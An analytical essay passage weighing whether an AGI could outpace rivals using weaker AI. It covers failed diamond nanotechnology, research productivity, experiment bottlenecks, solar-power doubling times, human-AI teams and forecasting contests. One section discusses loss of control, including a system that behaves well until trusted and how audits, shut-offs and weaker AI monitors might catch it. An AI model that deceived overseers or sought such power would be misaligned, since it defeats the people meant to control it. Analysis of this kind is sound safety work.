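The most ambitious attempt to make Drexler's ideas work was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk, take in natural gas and make diamond-like products. The group expected to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) reviewed what became of the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*.

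The group's first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool at this scale holds atoms by bonding to them, so it has to press them against the surface until they bond to that as well, and then break its own bond without breaking the new one. In the group's calculations, the atoms attached to the surface easily but tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back, because that took less energy than leaving them behind. In one set of simulations, a tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would stick together if they touched.

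Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only one in the collaboration to do experiments. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few images of the surface, which were too blurred to show whether a tool had left an atom behind. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and made a tiny switch they could flip by pushing it. The work on diamond stopped, and titotal found hardly any mention of the subject in the literature after 2013. Moriarty added that nobody had yet used such instruments to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

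The failure shows that a decade of calculations can miss the obstacle that stops the first experiment, but ten months in one laboratory is too small an effort to show that diamond nanotechnology is impossible. Other kinds of nanotechnology have done much better. Chemists have made molecular motors, and biologists can fold DNA into boxes and flasks. One team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. These results fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the way forward starts with biology, though titotal doubted that a biological machine would be any better at keeping diamond tools from sticking.

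### Disagreements about what is possible and about when

titotal guessed that nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the current rate was beside the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, and he broke the question into parts.

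| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory of diamond-like material is possible | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-copying machine well beyond living cells is possible | About 95% | Above 95%, but perhaps not far beyond |
| A million superintelligences could build one in a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

Both men described these as guesses. They disagree strongly about whether diamond would work, which is a question of what is possible. But Kokotajlo gave only a 5 per cent chance that superintelligences would use diamond, since some other material would probably be easier. If any material is allowed, they disagree mainly about how long the work would take. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of good ideas, while titotal expected laboratory work to slow them down. Yudkowsky and Soares also separate what is possible from how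 soon it could happen. Their claim that a superintelligence could build such machines soon is only a best guess, which they make because they think most of the work is thinking.

Calculations from physics have a better record on what is possible than on when it will happen. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit into a speck of dust an eighth of a millimetre wide. A two-terabyte memory card now holds about a fifty-seventh of that in a chip less than a millimetre across, so he had the right idea decades early. But in 1995 Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive by 2010.

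The date matters for an AGI's advantage because earlier progress can shorten the time the AGI has such an invention to itself. This example uses titotal's 60 years as the amount of progress needed, and the illustrative speeds from earlier of 30 years of progress a year for the AGI and 10 for everyone else. If weaker AI has already supplied 15 of the 60 years, the AGI needs another 18 months and the others need four and a half years, so the AGI has the technology to itself for three years. If weaker AI has supplied 55 of them, the AGI needs two months and the others need six, so its lead is only four months. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, even four months could be enough, but only if the machines spread as fast as Freitas calculated.

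### Why each step takes more research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, the pace since the early 1970s, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

Their calculation uses a simple identity:

rate of progress = number of researchers × research productivity

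Bloom and colleagues measured the number of researchers by adding up what the main semiconductor firms spent on research and dividing by the wages of skilled workers. Since the rate of progress stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen as fast as the number of researchers grew, by about 6.8 per cent a year. In their 2017 working paper, the fall across the industry between 1971 and 2014 ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they count.

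"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort has risen without speeding up growth in almost every case it covers. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little. A later study by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method to other countries and found the problem there too.

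The 6.8 per cent yearly fall in research productivity depends on how much research is being done. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because so many researchers were working on them, which used up the easier ideas sooner. The increase in difficulty per doubling is therefore a more useful measure than the increase per year. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years is 21.5 doublings, and if the research needed grew 18-fold over that time, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the last.

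An AGI therefore slows down only if its research effort grows by less than that. The table is based on the assumptions that the next doubling would take two years with today's effort and that the 14 per cent trend continues. It does not include the time needed to build factories.

| Research effort | Time for ten more doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 39 years |
| Grows 14 per cent with each doubling, as it has until now | 20 years |
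| Rises tenfold at once, then stays the same | 4 years |
| Rises tenfold at once, then doubles with each doubling | Under 6 months |

Human institutions took four decades to increase the effort 18-fold, because they had to train and pay people. A company with an AGI could do it by running more copies. If it then stopped adding copies, each doubling would take longer than the last, from about ten weeks for the first to eight months for the tenth, but even the tenth would be three times as fast as today. Ten times as many researchers may not get ten times as much done, since some will duplicate each other's work. In a check on their results, Bloom and colleagues used a formula in which tenfold effort counts as only 5.6-fold. With that formula, the ten doublings would take about seven years instead of four if the other figures stayed the same.

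Falling research productivity is thus compatible with accelerating progress. The returns parameter r for the chip trend is about 5, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, but that growth didn't happen because people still had to do most of the research.

Other fields make much less progress for the same research effort. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seeds grew between 6-fold and 23-fold in 40 years. So an AGI that made rapid progress in chips might still improve crops slowly.

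An AGI would probably reach the physical limits of conventional chips before the research became too hard. Even with the smallest transistors that Ho and colleagues consider feasible, density in a single layer could double only about ten times. Suppose weaker AI has already doubled both density and efficiency five times when the AGI appears. On the same trend, the next doubling would need only about twice as much research as it would today, which a company could supply by running twice as many copies. But only a factor of 6.5 would remain of the 207-fold improvement in efficiency, and the AGI's rivals would already have the first factor of 32. Molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, has limits so far off that weaker AI is unlikely to reach them before an AGI appears. Nobody can yet estimate how fast that research gets harder, because Moriarty's team never completed the first step.

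## Whether experiments would hold back a faster designer, 2023–2026

When Moriarty's team stopped working on diamond, it still had no clear image of what its tools had done, and faster thinking alone would not have produced one. Getting such an image is a serial bottleneck, a step that must finish before the next can begin and that more thinking does not shorten. An AGI's gain from thinking quickly depends on how many of these steps its research involves and whether it can find a way around them.

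### What faster thinking can do by itself

Suppose that a share c of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments. If thinking becomes s times as fast and experiments take as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c/s)

With c = 0.5 and s = 1,000, the gain is just under 2, and even instant thinking would raise it only to 2. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book. Their example is a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

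But they don't think the experiments would take as long as before. If a better designer also cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of e, the gain becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − c)/e + c/s)

The table gives the results when thinking is 1,000 times as fast.

| Share of time now spent thinking | Experiments take as long as before | Experiments take a tenth as long | Experiments take a hundredth as long |
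|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 11 times | 110 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times | 180 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 92 times | 530 times |

The formula also shows how a bottleneck affects an AGI's lead. Suppose that the AGI thinks 1,000 times as fast as people, that its rivals have weaker AI that thinks ten times as fast as people, and that half of all research time now goes on experiments. If nobody can shorten the experiments, the AGI does research only 10 per cent faster than its rivals, even though it thinks 100 times as fast as they do. If both sides can shorten them tenfold, the AGI does research about twice as fast as its rivals. If only the AGI can, it does research 11 times as fast. So a large lead requires the AGI to be better than weaker AI at doing without experiments, as well as faster at thinking.

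### Ways to do without experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a designer could avoid waiting for slow experiments. It can sometimes find the answer in old data or in a simulation, as AI systems have done in learning to control robots. It can look for a quicker test, run many quick but unreliable tests side by side, or change many things at once and work out afterwards which change had which effect. It can also build faster instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares wonder, for instance, whether an AI could order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, and whether bacteria could take instructions by radio. Or it can skip the test and build something that will work whichever of its best guesses is right.

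Some of these methods save time by using far more experiments. Suppose a project needs four experiments in sequence, each with ten possible results, and each result determines what to try next. To run everything at once, the designer has to cover every possible result, which takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments. If the designer knows enough to narrow each experiment to two likely results, it needs only 15. A better theory can therefore save time even when the experiments themselves can't be sped up, provided that the true result is among the expected ones.

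The historical evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares give is mixed. They point out that the Human Genome Project finished two years early, after better methods let it do most of the mapping in its last two years. But taking 13 years instead of 15 is only a 15 per cent speed-up. Later machines cut the cost of reading a human genome from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 some twenty years later. Researchers can evidently remove a bottleneck almost completely, but this one took decades, and somebody had to build and test every new machine.

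They also cite space probes, which engineers try very hard to get right before launch because each attempt costs so much. But the first six probes in NASA's Ranger programme to photograph the Moon failed before the seventh succeeded in 1964.

General relativity is a better example. Einstein predicted in 1911 that gravity would bend starlight, but his figure was half the right size. He corrected it by 1915 through theory alone, and astronomers confirmed the new figure in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody had needed to wait for that confirmation, because general relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Still, gravity follows a few simple laws, and astronomers had already measured the planets very precisely, whereas a drug designer has no comparable theory of the human body.

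### Systems that nobody can predict for long

A simulation can replace an experiment only if it gives the right answer. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that for some systems no simulation can do this for long, however intelligent its designer. Their examples are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed weather forecasts are worse than a guess based on past climate records. Better measurements help very little, because each extra day of reliable forecasting requires cutting the initial error by the same factor again.

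In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to the forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. If an error of one centimetre is acceptable, measuring the position to a tenth of a millimetre is enough to forecast about three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

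Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They accept that performance well above human level is still possible on many tasks, and that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable.

A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* replied that the better you can control what happens, the less you need to forecast it. Another, on the forum copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, said they would ask an AI for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Both replies work well for engineering. Engineers can't forecast every gust that will hit an airliner, so they give it strong wings and controls that correct its course. The atoms in a folding protein also move chaotically, yet AlphaFold can usually predict the protein's final shape.

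Chaos is a bigger obstacle when the designer must work with a system it didn't choose, such as an epidemic or a patient's immune system. An AGI would have to keep observing such systems and adjusting its plans, as people do.

### Skills that may need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a different reason why an AI couldn't work everything out inside a data centre. Reed argues that AI systems get good at whatever they can practise, and that for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. The internet has a great deal of code, which is a direct example of programmers' work, but for raising money or fighting a war it has mostly commentary. Reed compares learning from this commentary to training AlphaZero on chess articles instead of games.

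He doesn't think AI researchers could fill the gap with simulations, because they would have no way to check whether success in the simulation carried over to the real task. Even in software, he reports, the people who maintain the programs would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept for a well-known set of programming problems. In markets, he adds, the necessary information doesn't exist until customers have made their choices.

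If Reed is right, earlier progress matters a great deal to an AGI's advantage. Companies that had already used weaker AI in factories, hospitals and armies would have the practice data, and a new AGI would have to buy it, steal it or gather its own.

Reed's argument is strongest for tasks that depend on how other people react. It is weaker for engineering, where simulations based on known physics can test a design independently of the designer, for example by showing that a bridge would collapse. Reed also considers an AI that learns so efficiently that it masters each job soon after deployment. He doubts that researchers could develop a learning method that efficient without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But they would have software, mathematics, games and simulated machines, which is a fairly wide range. People also often learn unfamiliar jobs in months.

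### A model in which every test takes time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to calculate how much intelligence could speed up research without shortening the tests. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, simulated a researcher with a pool of hypotheses, only some of which are fruitful. The researcher tests one at a time, and some hypotheses become testable only after others have succeeded.

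Intelligence in this model is the probability β that the researcher picks the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk set β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. If half of the hypotheses in the pool are productive, the superintelligence picks a productive one only 1.7 times as often, because even a random guess succeeds half the time. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. In the simulations, the superintelligence finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

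Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would still have to wait months or years for major breakthroughs in the physical world. But his figures also imply a very large lead over ordinary researchers. In his simulation of physical research, even a researcher who always picks the best hypothesis needs about nine tests. The superintelligence needs nine or ten, and an ordinary researcher needs more than 80. If each test takes a month, the superintelligence finishes in under a year and the ordinary researcher in about seven years.

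The limit of 9 depends on values of β that Luuk chose rather than measured. If an ordinary researcher had a β of 0.01, the limit would be 90. His model also gives every test a fixed length and allows no parallel tests, which excludes most of the shortcuts that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Luuk says the model is not empirical, and he makes an exception for purely digital research, where tests can be very quick.

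Luuk's examples from drug development are better evidence than the simulation. Chemists need days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. He also notes that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012. But by then they had used the underlying theory successfully for decades, so slow confirmation does not always delay the work that depends on it.

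### Two forecasts of a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He rejected two extreme views, that superior intelligence would transform the world almost at once and that it would add very little. He wanted to ask how much adding intelligence helps, just as economists study how much output rises when a company adds a worker or a machine.

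Amodei's forecast assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and does everything a biologist does, including directing laboratory work. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he inferred that the discoveries depend on skill. He thought AI could make them at least ten times as often.

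Successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories, so repeated success isn't due to skill alone. By the bottleneck formula, a project speeds up tenfold only if unavoidable waiting is at most a tenth of its present length. New drugs typically take ten years or more to reach patients, and clinical trials account for more than half of that. Amodei's forecast is more plausible for the number of discoveries than for the time each treatment takes to reach patients, because laboratories can run ten times as many projects in parallel.

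This may also be why he was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one year, since running more projects at once doesn't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for the whole five to ten years. Amodei had addressed this in a footnote. He expected AI to improve itself, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of decreasing returns to intelligence. He gave no measurement of how quickly those returns decrease.

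William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report, tried to calculate the speed-up for technology as a whole. They concluded that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. In their model,

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents, which come from Bloom and colleagues, allow for duplicated work (0.75) and for ideas getting harder to find (2.4). To make a century of progress in ten years, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade.

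That figure is based on treating all research as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that thinking contributes 70 per cent of research effort, and laboratories and physical labour the other 30. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, thinking must increase about 7,400-fold under their formula, and they allow for 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which is about 1,000 times the increase they allow for.

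The result depends heavily on the formula used to combine thinking with laboratory work. If more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, as one formula assumes, 10,000 times as much thinking with the same laboratories raises the initial rate of progress about 126-fold. Under the bottleneck formula, a project that now spends 70 per cent of its time on thinking could never speed up more than 3.3-fold, because the other 30 per cent would take as long as before. Real research presumably falls somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured where.

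In a footnote, they try a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work that doesn't depend on earlier experiments. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up progress about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this model.

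They argue that slow fields needn't hold back average progress if other fields advance enormously. They also expect AI to put vast effort into designing the most useful experiments. But we can infer little from average progress about whether an AGI could soon make a particular weapon. For example, an AGI that made a century's progress in mathematics still couldn't build a nanofactory soon if the chemistry took thirty years.

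### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a way to deal with this. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, thinks people have worked hard on how good AI might become and hardly at all on how difficult particular inventions are. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Its proposal has three steps:

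1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. Specify the AI, including how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

This is exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI's main example of the older kind is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He used the equation

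speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

An orbiting spacecraft moves at about 8 kilometres a second. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres a second, the rocket has to weigh about seven times as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. At 1 kilometre a second, roughly what gunpowder gives, it would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much. So Tsiolkovsky could tell from his rocket equation that liquid fuel would work and gunpowder wouldn't, without building either rocket. He couldn't use it to work out how long it would take to make an engine that didn't explode.

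Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that a full list of failures might look much worse. It also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, smarter ones still might, but that finding would show what they would have to do better.

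### Binder's solar power system

The only public example Epoch AI could find is by Damon Binder, a physicist who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), he asks how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its energy supply. A solar panel's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Even if nothing else limited growth, the energy supply couldn't double in less than about 70 per cent of that time.

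Ordinary solar panels take about a year to pay back their energy, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designed panels to last one year. They are sheets of plastic film that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as ordinary panels, and robots would roll them out and staple them to the ground. His calculation goes like this:

- A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25 per cent efficiency and with a fifth of the output lost to dust, heat and wiring, a panel delivers 40 watts per square metre.
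- Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 megajoules, or about 0.1 megajoules per watt.
- Batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line bring the total to 0.9 megajoules per watt.
- One watt delivers 0.9 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

The arithmetic is correct, and the result doesn't depend much on the panels. The 25 per cent efficiency is optimistic, because it is the top of the range Binder expects and the laboratory record for this kind of cell is 28 per cent. But nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into cables, converters and the power line, so if the panels reached only 15 per cent, the payback time would rise to about 12 days. The batteries hold about 12 hours of supply, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days.

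Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| The solar power system only | 7 days |
| Lightweight factories as well | 13 days |
| Lightweight factories, with delays in supply and construction | 16 days |
| Factories like today's, without delays | 32 days |

The figures for the factories are less reliable. Binder had the AI model Claude design the lightest workable version of each of 36 kinds of plant and estimate how long it would take to build. Most of the estimates were two or three weeks, though estimates for the hottest furnaces ran up to five weeks. Forethought says Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months, which it treats as extremely fast.

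If every plant took ten months to build, Binder's method would still give a doubling time of only about 45 days. This assumes that the energy supply would grow about a hundredfold during those ten months, so the robots would have to start building factories for a system 100 times the size of the existing one. There might be enough energy for that, but there would also have to be enough robots.

Binder presents these figures as limits set by energy, and he says that robots, vehicles and chips may hold growth back more. His own estimates suggest they would. He finds that with today's production methods and robots in place of workers, the whole economy could double in about seven months at best, or about five and a half if energy were free. He has estimated that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years starting from today's economy, which makes few of the necessary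 machines.

Materials would also run short. A system as large as today's world energy supply would need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine for its panels, roughly 50 years of current production. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, which the system would reach about 40 days later if it doubled every 16 days. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium, but the plants for this would also have to be built.

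Nearly every part of the system needs construction or testing as well as design.

| Part | What a designer can calculate | What somebody has to build or test |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | How thick each layer must be | Factories for a film that nobody yet makes on a large scale |
| Batteries | Materials and energy for each unit stored | A catalyst that has to last a year but has so far run for only hundreds of hours |
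| Power line | The best voltage and thickness | Towers and cables over 1,000 kilometres |
| Factories | The lightest workable plant | 36 kinds of plant, some with linings that crack if they heat up too quickly |
| Robots and chips | Left out of the estimate | Their own mines, factories and suppliers |

Durability testing turns out not to be much of a bottleneck. Testing whether a panel survives a year outdoors takes a year, unless heat and damp can age it faster in a laboratory. But a panel that failed after three months would already have produced more than eight times the energy used to make it, so robots could install the panels before anyone knew how long they would last. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of shortcut, in which a good design makes the test unnecessary.

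The assumption of abundant robot labour is harder to check. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That is correct if the robot can do the worker's job, which general-purpose robots mostly can't yet. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects growth to begin with AI directing human workers, and to be slower than the improvement of AI itself. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on a forum thought the analysis showed that such growth was possible but did very little to establish how likely it was.

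An AGI's lead depends heavily on whether industry doubles in weeks or months. If industry doubles every 16 days, a company that starts a month before its rivals stays nearly four times their size. If industry doubles every seven months, the same head start makes the company only 10 per cent larger. The solar design itself would give an AGI no advantage, because Binder worked it out with help from weaker AI and published it.

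## Whether people using AI would match an AGI, 2025–2026

Binder had an AI model to help him work out his solar power system. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AGI should be compared with people like him, who have whatever AI is available at the time. Many warnings about superintelligence compare it with unaided people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think makes its advantage look much larger than it would be.

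### Capability and power

Human brains have changed very little since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from knowledge and tools more than from biology, and that modern people are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. They see AI as another of these tools, one that makes its users more capable as it improves.

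Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world. In their view, people lose control of AI in two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems power. Then those systems act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power.

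The essay therefore makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. An AI might be far better than any human team at designing weapons but have no access to a laboratory. Or an AI no better than a bank's own staff might control all the bank's payments because the managers found that convenient.

The claim about power relies mostly on ordinary safety engineering. An organisation can give each system only the access its task requires, audit its actions, install automatic shut-offs, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

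A system that behaves well only until people trust it would pass that test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI. This is more convincing when whoever is monitoring the system is nearly as capable as it is. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because much of it is secret. That is a big omission when asking whether an AGI could dominate the world, since armed forces have stronger reasons than most companies to give a capable system power.

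### What the person adds to the team

Suppose an AI working alone performs at level A and a person working with it adds h, so the team performs at A + h. As long as h isn't negative, the AI can't outperform the team. This is true even in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the person can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves. So the claim that AI is no more capable than people using AI can be true however good AI gets, even if the people contribute nothing.

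It says more when the team has to use a different AI. Let G be the performance of an AGI and W that of the best AI its rivals have. The rivals keep up only if

W + h ≥ G

People can't use an AGI that is working against them, so they have W, not G. If h is zero, they need an AI as good as the AGI, and the argument becomes Christiano's, that others will have AI nearly as good by then.

In chess, h was substantial for a while and then disappeared. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Today's best programs play so well that a human partner who overrules them usually makes the result worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They argue that people lose at chess because they are slow, and that most work doesn't depend on long, fast calculations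 or quick reactions. When work does require such speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

The best-known attempt to measure what people add to AI, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The outcome depended on which of them was better alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69, evidently because people who were worse than the AI couldn't tell when to trust it.

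Most of those experiments used AI from before the modern chatbots, but the problem didn't go away with better models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Members of the public did even worse in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), which had 1,298 participants. The chatbots named a relevant illness in 95 per cent of cases when they received the full description. People using them named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them, often because they left out important details or missed the right suggestion. Practice and better software would presumably help, and these models are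 now old, but the results show that a person can easily make h negative.

A team can always bring h back up to zero by leaving the decision to the AI, but then the person isn't really in control of the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem. They expect that a person who has to approve everything an AI does will either start approving things automatically or lose out to a less careful competitor, so they prefer audits and monitoring to constant approval.

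In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt a new technology, which weakens the comparison further. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If people are this slow to adopt AI, an AGI's competitors may be people who use AI rather poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the same obstacles would slow anyone trying to use the AGI. That seems right for hospitals and banks, but a company that runs AGI in its own research department has far fewer people to persuade.

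### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are two tasks that trained people already perform almost as accurately as the randomness of events allows, and one is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, especially teams of them.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Because this ability can be built so cheaply, it is unlikely to stay with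 a single owner for long.

The result is only loosely related to the prediction. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and they competed as individuals. The questions all resolved within four months and included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics.

Metaculus also runs a series of tournaments that fit the prediction better. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as the bots, and it combines the forecasts of each side into a single team forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

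100 × ln(p_bots ÷ p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the scores into probabilities as if every question had been of this kind.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, as a share of the Pros' |
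|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The Pros' lead in both 2026 tournaments was small enough to be luck. In the spring they did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots a spring range of −4.87 to 2.37, so they may even have been slightly better than the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in the summer.

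So far the prediction has held. AI has caught up with a team of trained forecasters but hasn't clearly passed it, although geopolitics was only one of many subjects in the tournaments. Both sides may have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the bots may still be improving and just happen to be near the human level now. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best records, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This means ordinary forecasters were far from the limit, and nobody has shown that superforecasters are near it.

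Other comparisons are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own set of questions. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how well they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. It adds that some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with geopolitics. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but these are reasonable criticisms. It also pointed to the large lead that the Pros on Metaculus had held until then, but that lead has since almost vanished in tournaments where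 the human forecasts were new each time.

The Pros may have used AI too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis. If the Pros did the same, the tournaments compared AI with people using AI, and the near-tie means that the people added little.

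To make plans, an AI would need to answer a harder kind of question, about what will happen if someone takes a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions, and were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

### Persuading people

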